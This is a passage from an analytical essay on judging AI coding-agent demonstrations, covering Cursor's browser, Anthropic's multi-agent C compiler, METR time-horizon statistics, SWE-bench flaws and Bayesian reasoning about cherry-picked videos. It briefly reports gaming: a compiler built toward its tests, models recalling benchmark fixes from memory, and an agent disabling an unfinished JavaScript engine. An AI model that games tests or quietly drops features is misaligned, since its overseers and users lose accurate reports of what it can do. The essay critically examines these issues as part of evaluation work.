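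The critic, embedding-shapes, then tried the same task. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reported on 27 January that embedding-shapes had built a 20,000-line browser in three days by directing a single agent, OpenAI's Codex. The browser used none of the ready-made Rust libraries that FastRender had borrowed, only the image and text functions built into Windows, macOS and Linux. When Willison opened his own site in it, everything was in the right place except for one missing image.

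On Hacker News, embedding-shape wrote that the agent had used GPT-5.2 and worked from one file of project requirements and another of general instructions. Cursor had used the same model, so a better model can't explain why so much less code was enough. But the small browser does less. Feedbagel's *Building a Basic HTML/CSS Browser Using Human Intelligence and AI Assistance* notes that it can't run JavaScript. FastRender couldn't at the time either, because one of its agents had switched off its unfinished JavaScript engine. Willison judged both browsers by opening a few pages, which is not enough to say which displays the web more accurately.

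The two projects also tested different things. Cursor was testing whether thousands of agents could work together unsupervised for a week, and Lin told Willison that the browser was only a way to measure this. A skilled programmer guided the critic's agent throughout. Its success therefore shows that a person directing an agent could by then build a basic browser with few resources, but not that one agent could have built it alone.

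Cursor's demonstration misled people about what agents could do, both by overstating how finished and original its browser was and by making the task look more expensive than it was. Willison admitted he had thought a browser would require a sophisticated system of many agents and millions of lines of code. Software Improvement Group estimates that Cursor's experiment would have cost several million dollars at list prices. A forecaster who took that as the price of a simple browser would have expected few people to be able to build one. But eleven days after exposing the failed builds, the critic showed that a simple browser could be built for less.

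That outcome favors the preview reading, because the disputed ability was real and an outsider could reproduce something close to it in under two weeks. Anyone who had inferred from the 34 errors that agents couldn't build a browser would have been wrong almost at once. But the noise reading fits the figures that made the announcement famous, because the number of agents, the length of the run and the amount of code were poor measures of the browser's quality. A more useful figure would have been the share of public conformance tests the browser passed, which Lin's post didn't give.

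### Anthropic's C compiler

Three weeks after Cursor's announcement, Anthropic published a similar project and disclosed much more about it. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run, for the programming language C. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines, can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites he tried.

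Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the tests. When an agent finished one task, a simple loop started it on the next, and a text file showed the other agents which tasks were taken. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. It failed when the agents tried to compile Linux, because all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His test program compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had compiled, and the agents could narrow it down. This allowed each agent to work on different bugs.

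Carlini published a list of the compiler's limits:

- It relies on GCC for a small part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs. Claude's own version came to over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of producing a program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video.
- The programs it produces are slower than those GCC makes with all its optimizations turned off.
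- New features and repairs often broke something that had worked, and the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

Outsiders confirmed much of this and found more. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) compares Claude's compiler with GCC on SQLite, a widely used database program. Claude's compiler needed 5.9 times as much memory, and its optimization settings had no effect, although Carlini had asked for an optimizing compiler. It also failed at first on "Hello World", a beginner's first program, because it couldn't find the standard header files. A programmer in the forum thread *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* had the same problem, then timed a small mathematical program at 9.52 seconds, compared with 2.89 for GCC at a high optimization setting.

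The compiler can build Linux but stumbles on "Hello World", which makes sense if the agents were working towards a particular set of tests. Chris Lattner, who created Clang, a major C compiler, came to a similar view after reading the code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the project "real progress" and compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early on. But several design choices looked to him like ways of passing tests, and he doubted that the compiler would cope well with programs outside its test suite.

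Lattner also saw nothing new in the design. The agents had no internet access and used no outside libraries, so Carlini called the work a "clean-room" implementation. But Lattner was sure the model had been trained on GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, and thought it had effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. He didn't consider this a fault, since he had learned from GCC himself. Still, "from scratch" needed qualifying here too, even though Anthropic's agents, unlike Cursor's, had not imported anyone's code.

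Carlini's project is more informative about progress than a single success would be, because he had given the same task to each model in the Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't build any large real program. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, produced one that could build Linux. Carlini wrote that he had not expected this to be possible so early in 2026.

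### Two forecasts revised

Earlier in January, Willison had predicted that by 2029 somebody would have built a full web browser mostly with AI help, and that it wouldn't even be surprising. He based this on the large public test suites available for browsers, which he called "the cheat code". After running FastRender on 19 January, he wrote that he might have been "off by three years", since it was roughly the quality he had had in mind. When he saw the one-agent browser eight days later, he raised the standard and said he expected a small team with AI assistance to build a production-grade browser by 2029.

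Willison was a little hard on himself, because a prediction that something will happen by 2029 isn't wrong if it happens early, and a program that couldn't run JavaScript was hardly a full browser. He sensibly revised his forecast after running the software, not after reading Cursor's announcement.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, published her predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence the same day as Cursor's post. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon reported by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record at the time was just under five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading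 company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%.

On 5 March, Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote that the forecast for software already looked much too low. She didn't take METR's 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, but the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and it had solved four of them reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

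Cotra also cited showcase projects in which agents had done work that would take people weeks or months, including a browser, the C compiler and the port of a giant game. The links in her original post show that the game was SimCity, ported in four days. The browser link leads to a page of Cursor's documentation, so she presumably meant FastRender. She wrote that these projects had gone better than most people expected and better than a naive reading of METR's figures would suggest.

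Most of her revision could have come from METR's measurement alone. A 12-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 32 hours after ten months, already above her January median, and one that doubles every three and a half months reaches about 87 hours. The showcase projects may account for some of the remaining gap to 100 hours, but her post doesn't separate their effect from the measurement's. The projects didn't raise her 10% estimate for automated AI research. Other forecasters had told her it seemed a bit high, and after February she thought it was about right again.

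The projects added evidence about work that takes months, which METR's tasks didn't cover. Cotra suggested that most big software projects consist of many smaller ones, which would explain how agents with a 12-hour horizon could finish them. Planner agents can divide the work, and each worker needs to succeed only at its own piece. She doubted that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

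### What public code made possible

Outsiders corrected Cursor's claims far faster than Cognition's.

| | Devin | FastRender | Anthropic's C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 12 March 2024 | 14 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
| What outsiders could examine | Videos, benchmark patches and testing code | Full source code and its history | Full source code and its history |
| First detailed criticism | April 2024 | 2 days later | Within 4 days |
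| Hands-on report by someone the company hadn't chosen | January 2025 | Within 5 days | Within 4 days |

Cursor's critic could test the product directly, which Carl Brown couldn't do with Devin. Testing also gave a more useful answer, because Willison could later confirm that the browser worked from the same files that had revealed the failed builds. If Cursor had released only its video, the dispute might have lasted until somebody else built a browser.

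Readers can't tell from public code how often such projects succeed, though. The Decoder's article lists three others that Cursor's agents were still working on, including an Excel clone with 1.6 million lines of code and a Windows 7 emulator. Cursor chose to show the browser first, and readers of its post couldn't tell whether the others would ever run.

The browser and the compiler were also unusually easy to specify. Lin chose a browser partly for that reason, and put the official web standards in the project's files for the agents to consult. In early versions, screenshots were compared with correct ones, and the Rust compiler caught many other errors. Carlini had large test suites and could use GCC as a reference to find which files contained a fault. He warned that the tests had to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem."

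Few employers can give an agent anything like this. A customer who wants new software usually has a rough idea, some examples and no tests. Cotra made the same distinction in March. She thought agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified software, but expected them to need most of the year to reach that on METR's ordinary tasks, which leave more for the agent to work out. Lattner's objection goes further, because nobody can write tests for a new kind of program until someone has decided what it should do.

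## How reliable is the independent measurement?

The main evidence that coding agents caught up with the Devin videos comes from METR's time horizons and SWE-bench, and both have faults. Time horizons still grew rapidly in two re-analyses from late 2026, but the figure for any one recent model could be wrong by a factor of two. SWE-bench and most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can mark, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent is useful in ordinary work.

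### How METR estimates a time horizon

The longest of METR's 228 tasks take a person about 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR times the tasks. About four software engineers typically attempt each one, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that limits the influence of one very slow person. METR has no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate for those. Each model then attempts the tasks several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

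METR next fits a curve to each model's results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), a slightly rearranged form of the formula in a METR research note from March 2026. A computer searches for the values of *h* and *β* that best match the passes and fails. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

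The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if *β* is 0.5, it is a sixteenth. Both horizons are calculated from *h* and *β*, so the 80% figure is not a separate check on the 50% figure. METR (2026) warns that doing better on hard tasks can shorten a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the curve.

Failures on easy tasks can distort the result too. METR recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task that takes a person less than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine even though the hypothetical results were strictly better. The model's few real failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve fitted to its results, so the curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length.

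### Too few hard tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability. Opus 4.6 passed so many of the long tasks that the 95% interval around its 12-hour estimate runs from about 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates the interval by drawing new sets of tasks at random from its own set and refitting the curve each time. Some draws contain hardly any long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, so their estimates can be very large.

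The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, though that is twice as many as in the previous set (METR, 2026). Rein's colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. The 14.5-hour estimate predates METR's correction of its curve-fitting mistake.

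METR's March note tries several other reasonable ways to analyse the same results. Most of them lower the estimate.

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Leave out the 15% of tasks that METR has made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
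| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | 10% to 15% lower |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

The figures for how long tasks take humans are a large source of error. METR estimates that 80% of times from a single human attempt fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest will include many whose length METR has overestimated, so the horizons of the best models are probably too long. Cotra adds that METR has had to guess human times more often for long tasks than for short ones.

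The problem got worse with later models. In June 2026, a month after warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one programmer's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to do one.

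METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on The Information's reporting, says that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Newsroom America describes the human times for the new long tasks as estimates. The newest horizons may therefore depend more on expert opinion and less on measured times than the older ones did.

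### Which conclusions survive re-analysis?

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship, and their model predicted results more accurately than METR's on tasks not used to fit it. The assumption holds fairly well overall but fails for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for an AI than shorter ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

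If four-minute and half-hour tasks are about equally hard for an AI, the gap between Devin's 36-minute Upwork job and GPT-4 Turbo's four-minute time horizon was much smaller than it looks. In that case, an agent using GPT-4 Turbo might have managed quite a few half-hour jobs, and a company could have filmed one of them.

Nguyen and Fithian also looked at sets of repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. If each attempt succeeded independently with the probability METR's curve predicts, about 60% of the sets would be all passes or all fails. The actual share is 83%. Much of a model's unreliability thus comes from differences between tasks, and a second attempt at a failed task often fails too. METR also learns much less from running a model eight times on one task than from running it once on each of eight tasks.

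The two statisticians did not dispute the exponential growth. They calculated a general ability score for each model, and the rescaled scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems a good record of how much models have improved, though readers shouldn't take its minutes and hours too literally.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a second re-analysis, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler, concentrated on errors in the human times. METR treats these times as exact and ignores people who failed. Accounting for both never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but including the failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who fail a task would often have needed longer than those who succeed. If METR's engineers were systematically faster or slower than typical engineers,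 by as much as individual engineers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

An error of that size equals about 1.2 doublings. It would move the date when agents could do the jobs in the Devin videos by roughly four months if horizons double every three and a half months, or by roughly eight if they double every seven. The claim that agents caught up within one to two years is therefore only approximate, but correcting for such an error would not extend the gap to a decade.

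The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, which ErnestScribbler could not check. The long tasks would then have taken a typical programmer longer than METR recorded, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

Extending the trend into the future is much less reliable. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's data. All four fit the past data about equally well but disagreed strongly about later years. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the chart is choosing one of several possibilities with no basis in the data for preferring it.

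Another LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, seems to go too far in arguing that a model that solves one more task will land on the line, so the steady trend follows almost automatically from the shape of METR's curve. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates when it calculates a horizon, so nothing in the formula makes horizons grow steadily over time. The post argues more convincingly that AI companies deliberately train their models on the kinds of tasks METR uses, so progress on those tasks may be faster than progress elsewhere.

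### Work that needs judgment

METR's November update included tasks meant to test this. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, they found none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR specialises in designing evaluations, so its staff may be unusually hard to please, but they are also well placed to recognise a good design.

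METR had seen signs of the same weakness in June. Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no public model in METR's tests had solved. But on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

Critics raised the issue much earlier. In its first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, METR rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model then succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. But METR also reported that models were improving on messy tasks about as fast as on tidy ones, so the gap, though real in 2025, did not show that progress on messy work had stalled.

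Sayash Kapoor, who built CORE-Bench, told MIT Technology Review that METR's more creative tasks were a welcome change and that the models' poor results on them didn't surprise him. A person has to mark every answer, which makes these tasks expensive, and experts may disagree about the marks. As long as most tests leave out such tasks, published scores will make agents look closer to replacing a professional than they are.

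### Do high scores mean useful work?

METR has directly compared test results with usefulness. It recruited four maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents from 2024 and 2025 and decide whether they would merge each one (accept it into the project) or ask for changes. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of these, which gave METR a measure of how strict and inconsistent the reviews were.

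METR adjusted for this when it estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't fully solve the problem, and others had poor style. The sample was small, with four maintainers from three projects, but Devin's pull requests to popular GitHub projects had a similar acceptance rate.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial by METR, found that programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39%. The 16 programmers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, typically about two hours long, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. For those tasks, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5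 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. If experienced people can misjudge their own work this badly, a tester's good impression after half an hour with an agent is weak evidence. Much of the early praise for Devin was based on short trials like this.

The trial doesn't contradict the time horizons of early 2025, because METR measures those against people who are new to the code. The programmers in the trial knew their projects extremely well, so they had less to gain from help, and their high standards meant they had more to correct.

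METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. It covered 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI now appeared to save the returning programmers 18% of their time, with an interval from 38% saved to 9% lost. It appeared to save the new recruits 4%, with an interval from 15% saved to 9% lost. METR did not trust these estimates and decided to redesign the experiment. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the true saving was likely larger. Lower pay than in the first trial may also have changed who took part.

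A newer design avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the progress from one 2026 model to another made a practical difference on this task. But the design doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure.

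### Faulty tests and remembered answers

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. One of its models had not solved these 138 consistently. At least 59% of them had faulty tests that could reject a correct repair. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had requested.

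Those faulty problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI cites. An agent that solved every fair problem but none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, barely above the 81% that the leading models had already reached. Such errors are common in AI tests. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain mistakes, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating.

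OpenAI also found that its own model and models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of the original fixes from memory. The fixes had long been online in places where developers collect training data. This contamination makes the faulty tests even more misleading, because a model trained on the original fix may pass by reproducing the required function name, while a model that is better at programming but was not trained on the fix fails. OpenAI advised developers to instead report scores on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark.

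OpenAI had helped to create SWE-bench Verified and sells models tested on it, so it had a stake in its decision. Still, the faults it described resembled those Cognition had noticed in the full benchmark in 2024.

METR is better protected, because it keeps about 85% of its tasks private. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 still fell by 40% when it left out the public tasks, which could mean the model had trained on them. Most of the fall came from the five RE-Bench problems in machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of problem in general. If that explains the drop, it is another example of how much a few tasks can change the result.

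### Heavy reliance on METR

Forecasters would be safer if several organisations made similar measurements independently. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, August 2026) audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems and found that 52 of 71 substantive measurements came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 use the same tasks, human completion times and type of curve, so a mistake in any of these could affect them all.

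METR's true share of the measurements may be lower than 73%. Costa's selection is not a complete survey, and he built it to study whether computing power predicts ability, with time horizons as a central measure. METR has published both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 of the systems, which would account for all 52 of its measurements. Counting each pair once would reduce its share to about 58%, but it would also leave only 26 distinct METR results, because the two horizons for each system come from one curve.

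The audit found other gaps:

- None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a METR time horizon, so the trend describes only closed models.
- Only seven systems had both a time horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used to train them. That is too few to show how much of the progress came from larger training runs.
- When METR changed its task set in January 2026, the differences between models grew. A model with twice the horizon of another on the old tasks had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new ones.

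The last finding could make progress look faster than it was. By Costa's estimate, a seven-month doubling time on the old tasks would become slightly less than six months on the new ones, with no change in the models. But the estimate is based on only seven models, and the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. It is therefore risky to compare METR's original seven months directly with the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found on yet another set of tasks.

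### Errors that measurements and demonstrations share

The choice of tasks made agents look better than they would on a random sample of a programmer's work, in benchmarks as well as in Cognition's video. Cognition searched Upwork for a job about road damage. METR and the SWE-bench team had no product to sell, but they needed tasks that a program could grade, and agents handle those tasks best.

Companies also run many of the tests themselves and often choose which scores to announce, so a vendor's benchmark score shares some of the weaknesses of a launch video. Two METR reports were not fully independent either, because the company being tested had some control over what readers saw. Before publishing its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) let Anthropic review and edit the text, though METR approved the final version. In METR's longer *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration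 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed both arrangements.

A benchmark score has a large advantage over a video because it includes the failures. On launch day, readers could see from Cognition's benchmark score that Devin had failed on 491 of 570 issues, but they could not tell how many attempts Cognition had made for its videos. METR also publishes its data, so ErnestScribbler and the Berkeley statisticians could repeat its calculations and measure how much METR's choices affected the results.

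The remaining errors are also small compared with the progress METR recorded. Opus 4.6's lowest plausible horizon (5.3 hours) is about 40 times GPT-4 Turbo's highest (eight minutes).

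## How far should one successful demonstration move a forecast?

A forecaster who watches an agent succeed once doesn't know how often it fails. The success can be strong evidence that the agent is reliable if an outsider chose the task and the agent had only one attempt. If the vendor chose which attempt to show, the same success is almost no evidence of reliability, though it does mean the agent is probably not hopeless at the task. Forecasters can calculate the size of this difference with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

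### One success and two ways of choosing it

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities, and the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

Suppose a company announces an agent for small freelance programming jobs. Hypothesis A is that it succeeds on 80% of such jobs, and hypothesis B is that it succeeds on 5%. A forecaster gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%, so the odds of A to B are 1 to 4. An outsider then picks a job at random, and the agent succeeds on its only attempt. That result is 16 times as likely under A as under B, so the odds become 16 to 4, and the probability of A rises to 80%.

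If the vendor tries the agent on 50 jobs and publishes only the best result, it is practically certain to have a success to show under A. Under B, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.08, so the probability of A rises from 20% to 21%.

| Jobs the vendor may try | Chance of a success to show under B | Likelihood ratio of A to B | Probability of A afterwards |
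|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 52% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 50 | 92% | 1.08 | 21% |

The video could be identical in all four rows. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, explains the difference with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they picked those three flips before looking, the report favors the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. If they always report every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the report favors the tails-biased coin by 16 to 1. A forecaster likewise has to ask how likely this vendor was to publish this video.

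Viewers rarely know how many attempts the vendor made. If one attempt and 50 attempts seem equally likely, the likelihood ratio is about 1.8 and the probability of A rises to 32%. That estimate is probably too high, because a vendor whose agent usually fails has more reason to keep trying.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. Repeated attempts at one task are not, since Nguyen and Fithian found that agents mostly either pass every time or fail every time. Running a weak agent 50 times on the same job therefore gives it fewer chances to succeed than the formula implies, but running it on 50 different jobs gives it nearly as many. Cognition's search for a job about road damage may have mattered more than any retakes.

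### Possible or reliable?

A selected success is much better evidence against hypothesis C, that the agent can hardly do such jobs at all and succeeds only 0.1% of the time. Under C, even 50 attempts would produce at least one success only about 5% of the time, so the video is about 20 times more probable under A than under C.

If the forecaster began with 20% on A, 40% on B and 40% on C, the probabilities after the selected video are about 34%, 63% and 3%. The video nearly eliminates C, but A is still only about half as probable as B.

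Agents can complete far more tasks once than they can complete reliably. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated office tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim. Each model tried each task 20 times, and a program checked that the agent had changed the right records and no others. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 11%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded all 20 times on 48%. A company selling either model could film a success on most of these tasks, and viewers couldn't tell from the video which model was more reliable.

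Coding agents have the same problem. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, gave each agent three attempts per task. Scores fell by a factor of two to three when a task counted only if all three attempts succeeded, instead of at least one.

All of this assumes that the agent really did what the video shows. Under C, a vendor will seldom have a real success to publish, but it could fake one. If a vendor whose 50 attempts all failed has a 5% chance of faking a success, the video becomes twice as likely under C, and the likelihood ratio of A to C falls from about 20 to 10. If the chance of faking is 50%, the ratio is about 2.

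A forecaster can still use the genuine part of a partly false demonstration, such as the code Devin ran on screen or Gemini's answers about still images.

### How long until occasional success becomes dependable?

Hypotheses A, B and C describe an agent at the time of its video. A forecaster must also estimate how long it will take to get from occasional to dependable success, which no single video can show.

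METR's curve gives a rough estimate of how long it would take to go from a 5% success rate to 80%. On that curve, the ratio of failures to successes is (*t*/*h*)^*β*, where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The ratio is 19 at a 5% success rate and a quarter at 80%, so the horizon has to grow by a factor of 76^(1/*β*). GPT-5's two published horizons imply a *β* of about 0.65, which makes the factor about 800, or nearly ten doublings. That would take almost three years if horizons double every three and a half months, and more than five and a half years if they double every seven. Reaching 80% from C's 0.1% would take about five and a half years at the faster pace and almost eleven at the slower.

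The curve may be badly wrong at such low success rates, but the exercise shows how a selected video affects a forecast. The video makes C unlikely, which removes much of the chance of a very long wait for dependable agents. The forecaster is still nearly as unsure as before whether agents are dependable now or will be in three years. The pace of improvement used in this calculation comes entirely from measurements.

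An agent that sometimes succeeds may at least be easier to improve. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a model that does much better with several attempts than with one can already produce correct solutions, but not consistently. Developers can use reinforcement learning to make those solutions more common. But success in at least one of several attempts neither predicts nor limits what a model will achieve after training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with their automatic checks as the reward, and its success rate on a single attempt rose from 52% to 61%. That closed about a quarter of the gap to the 89% it had reached with 20 attempts.

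### What silence about failures means

What a vendor leaves out is also evidence. Economists have studied selective disclosure since around 1980. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) introduces the subject with an investor who watches a company's "impressive demonstration of its new technology".

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the main argument with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples each box holds and may be vague about the number but may not lie. If a label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. Because buyers assume the lowest number a label allows, the seller does best to print the true number.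 Economists call this process unraveling.

In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman has *N* pieces of data about a product and can hide but not falsify them. If the buyer has time to look at only *k* of them, the salesman shows the *k* best, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

A company that has tested its agent and could easily publish the success rate is in much the same position. If a vendor with an 80% agent would publish the rate 60% of the time, and a vendor with a 5% agent only 10% of the time, silence is less than half as probable under A as under B. Together, the silence and the video selected from 50 attempts lower the probability of A to about 11%, from 20% before the vendor released anything. These publication rates are invented, but silence is evidence against A whenever vendors with good results are more likely to publish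 them than vendors with poor ones.

Unraveling requires claims that buyers can check. Grossman observes that a doctor can state a class rank, but that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to verify. "The first AI software engineer" is too vague in the same way. Unraveling also fails, as *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) explains, when a good seller has no message that a bad one couldn't also send. A video of one success doesn't distinguish the two, because a bad seller could produce one as well.

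Another problem is that the public can't see failed attempts. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and did not explore the case where *N* can't be verified. *Strategic Costly Sample Selection* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2025), a work in progress, studies a sender who pays for each attempt and shows only the best one to a receiver who can't see how many there were. If the sender doesn't know how good the product is, the best result can always carry some information. This is harder to guarantee if the sender does know, because a sender with a poor product may make more attempts to imitate one with a good product. Vendors of coding agents can easily make extra attempts at a small job, since each one costs little.

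A company may also have an innocent reason for not publishing a success rate. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarizes two standard reasons for not disclosing information, which are that disclosure may be expensive or that the company may not have the information. A start-up in a hurry, for example, may never have measured its agent's success rate. But expense is a good excuse only if it is substantial. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure can survive unless disclosing would leave some firms worse off than being taken for the worst. Running an agent on 50 half-hour jobs is cheap, so a vendor that hasn't published the result deserves some suspicion. Repeating Anthropic's $20,000 compiler project 50 times would cost a million dollars, so we can infer little from the company's not having done it.

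How much a vendor discloses can also depend on the audience. According to *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), a sender may withhold information when the receiver has only a few actions to choose from. A customer deciding whether to pay $500 a month for Devin needed to know only whether it was good enough. Forecasters can revise a probability by any amount, but vendors make their videos mainly for customers and investors.

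People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders in laboratory games revealed good information and withheld bad, and that many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence when they had no repeated feedback. AI forecasters lack that feedback too, since they may wait years to find out whether they were right.

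Professional experience doesn't remove the error. In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, Koehler and Mercer (2009) found that the median advertised fund ranked at or above the 79th percentile for performance. Both financial professionals and novices treated the advertised returns as typical unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. A vendor can therefore stay silent about mediocre results with little penalty. That silence should lower a forecaster's estimate of an agent, but it doesn't justify assuming the worst.

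### What makes a demonstration informative?

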